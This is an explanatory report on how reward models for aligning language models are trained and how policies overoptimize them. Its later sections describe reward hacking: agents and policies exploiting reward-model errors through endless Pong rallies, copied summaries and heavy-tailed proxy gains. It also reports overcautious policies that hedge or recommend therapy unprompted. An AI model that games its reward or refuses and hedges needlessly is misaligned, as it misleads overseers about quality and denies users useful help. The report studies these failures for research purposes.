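# Reward models for aligning language models: from human preference pairs to scalable reward modelling

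## How a reward model learns from human comparisons

A reward model is a model trained to estimate how good a response to a prompt is, usually as a single number. Developers use reward models in place of human judgement when they train a language model by reinforcement learning, in which a system produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and shifts toward the kinds of output that received higher rewards. A training run can require millions of rewards, far more than people could supply by hand. In reinforcement learning, the rule that turns situations into actions is called the policy. Here the policy is the language model being trained, which turns prompts into responses.

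The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning. The first reward models for language learned from pairs of responses that people had ranked. They worked well enough to turn raw text predictors into usable assistants, but they needed a great deal of human labour, had flaws that policies could exploit, and lost accuracy on text unlike their training data. Later methods try to fix one or another of these weaknesses by using labels from other language models, pretraining on unannotated text, scores for single steps of a solution, written judgements, or written lists of criteria. Nearly all of them keep some part of the original method, so this report describes that method first.

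### Three stages of training

Training begins with a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a large amount of text. The model writes fluently but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good responses that people have written to sample prompts. The fine-tuned model then produces several responses to each of a new set of prompts, and people choose the ones they prefer. These choices form preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. A reward model learns to predict people's choices from this data. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers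 more likely.

Only the first two stages use human labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of its GPT-3 model. The first stage used about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers, the second used 33,000 prompts with human rankings, and the third used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

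The reward model is a language model with a different final layer. In an ordinary language model, the final layer converts the model's internal representation of the text into a probability for every possible next token. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started from their fine-tuned model and added a new linear layer that outputs a scalar reward, a single number. The reward model inherits whatever the language model already represents about grammar, facts and tone, so it only has to learn from the human labels which of those things people care about.

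### Why people compare answers instead of scoring them

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, also had difficulty getting consistent scores for text, and their tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Scores are probably less consistent because a strict labeller's 5 out of 10 may be a generous labeller's 7, and one person's standards drift over an afternoon. When a labeller compares two responses side by side, their strictness affects both equally and cancels out.

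A comparison loses information because it records which response was preferred but not by how much. Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of this loss with a simulated overseer that had access to the true reward. On simulated robots, fitting the reward model to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to the true reward totals, probably because the totals varied so much in size that they were hard to predict by regression. On Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. The main reason to use comparisons is therefore that people can make them reliably. They also make the statistical problem easier, but only in some domains.

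Labellers spend much of their time reading, which is a reason to show them more than two responses at once. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four responses, while Ouyang and colleagues asked for a full ranking of four to nine.

### From choices to scores

To get from choices to scores, the recipe borrows a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that every response has some positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. Write each strength as the exponential of a score r, so that scores can take any value, positive or negative. Then:

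P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^r(A) gives the second form. Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equivalently, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first option. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other.

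Fitting the model means choosing the network's weights so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. Multiplying the probabilities over all pairs, taking the logarithm and flipping the sign gives a quantity to minimize. For one pair, with prompt x, preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, it is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is 0.69, the model predicts that a person will choose A 69% of the time. If the label says A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the label says B, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. The size of the gradient determines how strongly training pushes on the gap between the scores. It equals the probability the model assigned to the response that the person did not choose, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69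 in the second. A label that matches a confident prediction therefore barely changes the model, while one that contradicts it changes the model a lot, even if the labeller made a mistake.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that one response in ten was random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. Under the plain formula, the chance of choosing the lower-scoring option falls toward zero as the score gap widens, but tired people press the wrong button at some constant rate however obvious the answer is.

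Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives 6.2 and 5.4. The difference is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss do not change. Because the loss depends only on score differences, the comparisons do not determine where zero lies. Each pair compares responses to a single prompt, so adding a different constant for every prompt would fit the labels equally well. A poem that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a tax explanation that scores 1. In practice, the network's smoothness keeps these offsets from being arbitrary, but the labels do not constrain them.

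Researchers usually set the zero point of the reward scale by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations. Shifting every score by the same amount is convenient for reinforcement learning but does not make scores comparable between prompts.

A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in several pairs and so contributed to several updates. They then processed all the pairs from one prompt together, so that each response passed through the network only once per update. This took less compute and considerably improved accuracy on unseen comparisons.

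### Turning scores into a better policy

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to maximize its score. Doing only that is a mistake, since the reward model has seen a limited range of text and its scores mean little outside it. The standard safeguard is a penalty on drift. If π is the policy under training and ρ is the model it started from, Ziegler and colleagues reward a response y to prompt x with:

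R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

The average of the logarithmic term over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence between the two models, which measures how far the policy has moved, in units called nats. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving. With β at 0.1, a response that the policy has made ten times likelier than it was at the start receives a penalty of 0.23. Stiennon and colleagues use the term to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep it near text that the reward model was trained on. In their experiments on writing style, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge style alone and also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

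Ziegler and colleagues give the best possible policy under this objective, in which π(y|x) is proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). This policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that increases with its score, then scales the probabilities to sum to one. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor, which the scaling cancels. The lack of a fixed zero therefore does little harm in training, although it would mislead anyone who used raw scores to compare answers to different questions.

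A reward model can also improve answers without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. This takes N times as much compute per answer. Researchers like it as a quick test of what a scoring method rewards, since raising N increases selection pressure in a controlled way. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts word overlap with a reference summary. As N grew, selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a substantially lower quality, than selection by any of the reward models.

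Several reinforcement learning algorithms have been used to train the policy. Early work used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs four models according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting policy for the KL penalty, and a value model that estimates how well a response is going while it is being written. The value model supplies a baseline, which helps separate the quality of a response from the ease of its prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value model. Instead, the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, four responses with scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5 have an average of 0.3 and advantages of about 1.47, 0.16,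 −0.33 and −1.31. The policy becomes more likely to write the first and less likely to write the last. Adding 5 to all four scores would not change the advantages. Lambert notes that GRPO is particularly popular for reasoning tasks.

### From video clips to InstructGPT

Researchers developed this method over five years, starting with tasks that didn't involve language. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. People watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and said which showed better behaviour. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well on most of the robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons per game, they matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some Atari games but never got past the first level of another,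 Qbert. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. It learned from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

Those experiments also produced an early case of overoptimization, in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model became outdated, and agents sometimes earned high scores from it through strange behavior. One agent learned to play Pong without losing or scoring points, repeating the same rally endlessly.

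A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the method into a research agenda in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They assumed that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from data, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. If both assumptions hold, people can train systems to do things that they could not do or demonstrate themselves. Leike and colleagues wanted "scalable" techniques, meaning ones that would keep working for agents with superhuman performance across many domains. This is a much stronger requirement than coping with more data or larger networks.

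Plain reward modelling fails once people can no longer judge the outcome. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which trains one agent on the narrower job of helping people evaluate, then uses it while training the next. To train an agent to write a novel, for example, one would first train assistants to summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose, because no labeller can read thousands of novels. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would grow or shrink from one helper to the next. They listed five obstacles: the amount of feedback needed, the shift between the training data and the agent's later behaviour, reward hacking (an agent's use of loopholes in its reward), outcomes too harmful to allow even once, and agents that fail to learn the right behaviour from a correct reward. The first three have shaped most of the work on reward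 models since.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, the version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (adjustable weights). 5,000 four-way comparisons were enough for the easy tasks, which were to continue a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. People preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. Summarization was harder, and the training went wrong. After 60,000 comparisons, the model was mostly copying whole sentences from its source. Copies made up 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers liked the copied summaries, preferring them to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news.

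The mathematics worked correctly, but the policy optimized what the labellers rewarded, which differed from what the researchers wanted. The researchers had told labellers to penalize inaccuracy but had not told them to penalize copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the hired labellers only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

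Stiennon and colleagues used the same task but changed how they collected labels. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and monitored their agreement with researchers. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The team collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries and trained policies of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of the advantage came from a general bias towards longer text, but with length controlled, people still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the references about 65% of the time.

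"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also tested what its reward model had learned. When summaries were edited to swap who did what to whom, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. Although it was trained only on Reddit posts, it agreed with labellers on news articles 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with each other.

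InstructGPT extended the method from a single task to the wide range of prompts that customers submitted. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, because they had found that training 175-billion-parameter reward models could be unstable. The 33,207 ranked training prompts contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many responses labellers ranked per prompt. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that GPT-3, even though it was less than a hundredth of the size. The tuning somewhat reduced performance on standard language benchmarks, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage.

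Ouyang and colleagues also split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose data they had trained on. The 2.8-point drop suggests that the models had learned more than the quirks of individual labellers.

Both figures should be compared with how often people agree with each other. Two of the training labellers made the same choice 72.6% of the time, and two labellers from a separate group, hired only for evaluation, did so 77.3% of the time. Suppose that labellers are drawn at random from one population with 72.6% agreement. A perfect model of that population would always pick the majority's choice, and it would match an individual label between 73% and 84% of the time. The match rate would be 73% if all the disagreement came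 from pairs on which labellers split evenly, and 84% if labellers disagreed equally often on every pair. A reward model at 70% or 72% therefore has much less room for improvement than its distance from 100% suggests, and accuracy on single human labels does not distinguish well between a good reward model and an excellent one.

### What the labels cost

The first experiments were cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of Atari labelling cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Labelling text is more expensive because labellers have to read it. Stiennon and colleagues report thousands of labeller hours and a lot of researcher time, plus 320 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor) to train the larger policy. Because of the expense, they did not collect an equal amount of high-quality human-written summaries for comparison.

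Reward models become more accurate with more comparisons, but slowly. Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points to the reward model's accuracy, while each doubling of the model's size added about 1.8. If the data trend continued, gaining about three more points would require expanding the dataset to half a million comparisons. At that rate, it is cheaper to train a larger model than to collect more comparisons, at least until disagreement among labellers limits accuracy.

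The reinforcement learning stage of the largest InstructGPT model took only 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Human labour was the scarcer resource. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, trained them, and revised their instructions during the project. To save money, they had most comparisons labelled by just one person each, so we mostly cannot tell from the dataset where people would have disagreed.

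Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip items that required knowledge they lacked. This is sensible quality control, but it leaves the reward model with the least data on the responses that are hardest to judge. Labellers' choices also reflect what their instructions emphasize. They put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model learned a different ordering from the one the researchers said they really cared about. The researchers also suspected that asking labellers to reward epistemic humility had taught InstructGPT to hedge. For example, when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict accurately.

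Labelling is also a recurring expense. As a policy improves, it writes text unlike the text that people labelled, so the reward model needs new comparisons to stay accurate. Ziegler and colleagues tried collecting labels continuously and retraining the reward model 19 times during a run. This gave better summaries than one fixed batch but made quality control harder, because by the time the system identified a careless worker, some of that worker's labels had already been used in training. They recommended collecting labels in large batches instead, and Stiennon and colleagues later did so.

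### Preferences that do not fit on one scale

Using a reward model assumes that one number per response can summarize what people want. The theoretical basis for this assumption is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947, which shows that a single utility function can represent someone's preferences if those preferences satisfy a few conditions. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course built on Lambert's textbook, essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. People's preferences shift during labelling and depend on context and framing. People also combine several qualities into one judgment, and when the choices are complex enough, they may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

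Preferences pooled from several labellers can be circular even when each labeller is consistent. For example, one labeller might rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No assignment of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, when the true figure is 67%.

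Division within the population is probably the more common problem. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, the reward model can represent that with a score gap of 0.41. But with β at 0.1, the formula for the best policy turns that gap into a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, in favour of A. If the starting model wrote both equally often, the new one will write A about 58 times for every B. The preference of 40% of people almost disappears from the output, even though every component has worked as designed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned their model to a particular set of labellers, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and that no single system could suit everyone's preferences at once. They suggested, as one remedy, a model that could take on the preferences of a specified group.

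A general preference model handles circular preferences more directly. It takes in the prompt and both responses together and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first, without scoring either response separately. It can therefore represent the three-way circle exactly. But without separate scores there is no single quantity to maximize, so training becomes a game in which methods such as Nash learning from human feedback search for a policy that no other policy would beat on average. A general preference model doesn't help with divided populations, because it still gives one probability per pair, and 50% can mean either that people have no preference or that two groups strongly disagree.

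*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, October 2026) compares two ways of estimating preferences among K responses to one prompt, using n labels on every pair. The more flexible general estimator treats each pair separately, so each estimate uses n labels. A scalar estimator gives each response one score and pools all K−1 comparisons that involve it. The paper derives an upper bound on each method's largest error across all pairs, and the general estimator's bound is larger by a factor of order √K. For 100 responses with 100 labels per pair, and a 5% chance of exceeding the bound, the formulas give a largest error of at most 0.25 in the general estimator's probabilities and at most 0.04 in the scalar estimator's. The general estimator would need about 37 times as many labels to match the scalar estimator's bound.

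Training a policy against a reward model pushes the policy toward the outputs that the reward model overrates most, so the largest error matters more than the average one. A reward model that can represent more kinds of preference may therefore be easier to exploit on the same labelling budget.

This reply compares upper bounds in a toy example, and Formenti and colleagues present it as a heuristic argument. The example assumes that true preferences fit a single scale, which is the point in dispute. If preferences are circular, the scalar model has an error that no number of labels will remove. A real preference model is also a neural network that shares information across pairs, so it should need fewer labels than an estimator that treats each pair separately. There is still a trade-off between two kinds of error. The scalar model is wrong in a fixed way about circular preferences, while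 the general model is more likely to be wrong in scattered places that a policy can find. The scattered errors matter more when human labels are scarce.

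## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a learned reward

A reward model that matches human choices 70% of the time makes many mistakes, but most of them do little harm when it only ranks ordinary responses. Training, however, pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, and a mistake in the policy's favour raises the score as much as a real improvement does.

### Why selecting for a score selects for its errors

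Suppose that a response's score (the proxy reward) is its true quality (the gold reward) plus an error that is unrelated to quality and averages zero across all responses. A response can score highly because of high quality, a positive error, or both. Extreme values of either are rare, so the highest-scoring response usually combines above-average quality with a positive error. The average error among the highest-scoring responses is therefore above zero.

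Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the model picks the best of 100 responses, the winner's score averages about 3.5, and half of that is error. Its true quality averages about 1.8, compared with 2.5 if one could select on quality directly. With 10,000 responses, the winner's average score rises to about 5.4 and its quality to 2.7. The selected response is better, but the gap between score and quality has grown from 1.8 to 2.7.

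Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed around zero, then:

expected gold reward = proxy reward × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Under this rule, more selection never makes responses worse, but gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy. In practice, gold reward often falls, so independent noise cannot be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy leaving the region covered by the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the labelled data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

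### The shape of the decline

Tracing this decline with human judges would be expensive, since every point on the curve needs many new labels. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead treated the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the ground truth and called it the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team kept a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

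Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas describe the gain in gold reward:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the optimization method and the reward model. In both formulas, a larger β makes the gain peak earlier.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Best-of-N sampling has a KL divergence of about log N − (N − 1)/N, so that peak corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses, and sampling more would use extra compute while lowering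 the gold reward.

For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain reaches zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The formula has an infinite slope at the very start of training, so it cannot hold there. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it still fitted when they ran best-of-60,000.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they could withstand more optimization. More labels also helped, but proxies of every size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same reward, so a KL value that is safe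 for one method may not be safe for another.

This design uses the gold model to define quality, so it leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want. The proxies also came from the same GPT-3 family as the gold model and may have shared some of its biases. Overoptimization in practice could therefore be worse than the curves indicate.

Evidence from human labels supports the same conclusion. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split Anthropic's human comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then optimized policies against the first model and checked them with the second. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first scored the policies higher than the second did. Larger reward models were more robust. This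 check can miss errors that both models share, and they also found that crowdworkers' ratings of the policies did not match the reward models' predictions.

Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of the policies trained against their reward model gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The harmlessness scores of these policies were near the top of the range in the training data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while their helpfulness scores still had room to rise.

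### How much optimization the labels can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller.

Their proof treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation σ. Raising the mean of that distribution by Δ requires a KL divergence of Δ²/(2σ²) nats, so a divergence of K nats limits the gain to at most σ√(2K).

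The label limit follows from the number of responses that the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and, in this model, give no information about any others, so a policy can do no better than pick the best labelled response that suits the prompt. If each response suits a given prompt with probability p, there are about 2pM candidates. The highest of n normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, which gives a ceiling of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) for any method of turning the labels into a policy.

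Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this ceiling. They take about √(2M) responses and rank them by comparing every pair. The policy then draws a random subset, small enough to stay within the KL budget, and picks its highest-ranked member. For large budgets, the result is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling.

With σ and p both set to 1, the ceiling rises as follows:

| Comparisons (M) | Ceiling on the gain, in standard deviations | KL budget at which the two limits meet, in nats |
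|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| 3,000 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| 30,000 | 4.7 | 11.0 |
| 300,000 | 5.2 | 13.3 |
| 3,000,000 | 5.6 | 15.6 |

Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the labelling cost by 500 but raises the ceiling by only 37%. Doubling the data again to 600,000 would add only about 0.13 standard deviations, and reaching a ceiling of 6 would take about 33 million comparisons. Each doubling also justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra KL, so a developer who buys more labels should loosen the KL limit only slightly.

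Collecting different labels is an alternative to collecting more of the same kind. In the formula, p counts as much as M, so a label that bears on twice as many prompts does as much as two ordinary ones. The proof also assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the responses' quality, so the bound does not cover labels aimed at the responses that a good policy writes.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its labels. They measured the peak gold reward on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When they drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of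 them, the fit fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

The experiment clearly shows that returns diminish steeply, but its support for the exact formula is weaker. Plain log M explained 99.0% in the first case and did slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. As the number of comparisons increased, so did the number of prompts, from 2 to 1,000, and the number of training updates, from 1 to 500. Longer training probably doesn't explain the main effect, since Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same data gave no better gold reward than one, while using four times as much data improved it.

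The theory and the test are also in some tension. Choosing among 8,192 responses uses only 8.0 nats of KL. Taken literally, the bound would make KL the tighter limit at 300,000 comparisons unless p were about 0.005 or lower, meaning that a labelled response is relevant to at most one prompt in 200. Such a low p may be realistic, but nobody has measured it. Aouad and colleagues also have not tested the formula with human labels or by training a policy.

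### Limiting how far the policy moves

The usual remedy is a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but no higher gold reward. The team warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Limiting KL can keep a policy from going past the peak in gold reward, but it doesn't raise that peak, and someone still has to find it.

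A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization can also prevent improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model design with open models and flipped a quarter of the preference labels. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to stop gold reward from falling, and this left the final policy substantially worse than it could have been.

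A small KL divergence can come with a large change in reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². The starting policy then writes a response with an error above 1,000 once in a million times. A new policy that wrote such responses once in a hundred times, and otherwise behaved as before, would raise the average proxy reward by at least 10 with a KL penalty of only about 0.08 nats. If it instead produced errors above 1,000,000, it would need them only once in 100,000 responses for the same gain, and the penalty would drop to about 0.00015 nats. A policy can make the penalty arbitrarily small by producing ever more extreme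 errors. Its true quality stays about the same as at the start, because nearly all its responses are unchanged.

This trick does not work when the errors have light tails. If the chance of an error above t is e^−t, extreme responses become rare so quickly that an average gain of 10 requires close to 10 nats of KL divergence, however extreme the responses are.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for token sequences that would score unusually high. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the base model by 13.35 nats of KL divergence and gain less than 0.03 in reward. Today's RLHF may therefore avoid the worst case. But light tails guarantee good results only if the reward model's errors are also independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think they are not in practice.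 Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, though a policy can still exploit smaller errors.

### Using several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, one may overrate a response that the others do not. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seed, and tried three ways to combine their scores. The first takes the average. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their average.

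Suppose that five reward models score one response 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all five score another response 1.8. The first response has the higher average, 2.0 against 1.8, because one model scored it 6. But its lowest score is 1, and its variance is 4, so its uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is 2.0 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. The second response scores 1.8 on both of these more cautious measures, so it ranks higher under either one.

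In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization with either cautious method. Final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with single reward models when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Plain averaging gave similar gains but overoptimized on the noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, removed the remaining overoptimization with no visible loss of performance.

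*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. Comparisons do not fix a zero point for each model's scores, so the lowest or median score across several models can be meaningless. The team therefore first added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models at each size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared pretraining agreed more, including on responses that models with different pretraining rated poorly.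 For summarization with the largest reward models, best-of-N selection beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared pretraining, and 90% with five that did not.

Even the more diverse ensembles shared errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Every ensemble member scored these changes as improvements, so neither averaging nor a penalty for disagreement could have prevented them. Members' scores tend to differ on cases near the boundary between good and bad, but far from the training data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

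This is also the main limit on pessimistic scoring, which lowers a response's score when the reward model's estimate is uncertain. The strategy is sound in theory. Aouad and colleagues' proof uses a proxy that scores each response at its expected quality given the labels, so a response gets an average score if the labels carry no information about it. A policy trained on that proxy is, on average, exactly as good as its scores indicate. Aouad and colleagues also cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues that a pessimistic reward estimate can succeed where the best-fitting one fails, if the data cover the relevant responses.

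Ordinary networks do not shrink their scores towards the average on unfamiliar text, so developers need another way to estimate uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. With a penalty weight of 10, it kept reinforcement learning stable for longer than the alternatives and gave the best final policy. The result depended on a suitable weight, and too large a penalty would discourage a policy from trying unfamiliar responses.

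### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much compute to run as a single model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *WARM* by averaging the models' weights instead of their scores. They fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained model, varying the data order and settings such as the learning rate, and then average each weight across the models. The resulting network takes no more compute to run than any one of them.

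Weight averaging works here because shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned models close enough together that the networks between them also work well, which is not normally true of unrelated networks. Ramé and colleagues use a simplified two-layer model to explain why the averaged model might beat an ensemble. Suppose a fraction p of training runs learn a feature. Averaging scores, as an ensemble does, gives that feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging weights gives it p². A feature that 90% of runs learn then counts 81 times as much as one that 10% learn, instead of 9 times as much. Features that only a few runs learn are more likely to reflect mislabelled examples. When the team swapped a quarter of the labels, the averaged model memorized fewer of the wrong ones than the ensemble did.

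On Reddit summaries, a policy trained against the averaged reward model beat one trained against the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. The same large language model judged these comparisons and supplied the training labels, so the win rate measures agreement with that model rather than with people. Quality still collapsed as training continued. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the collapse but did not raise peak quality.

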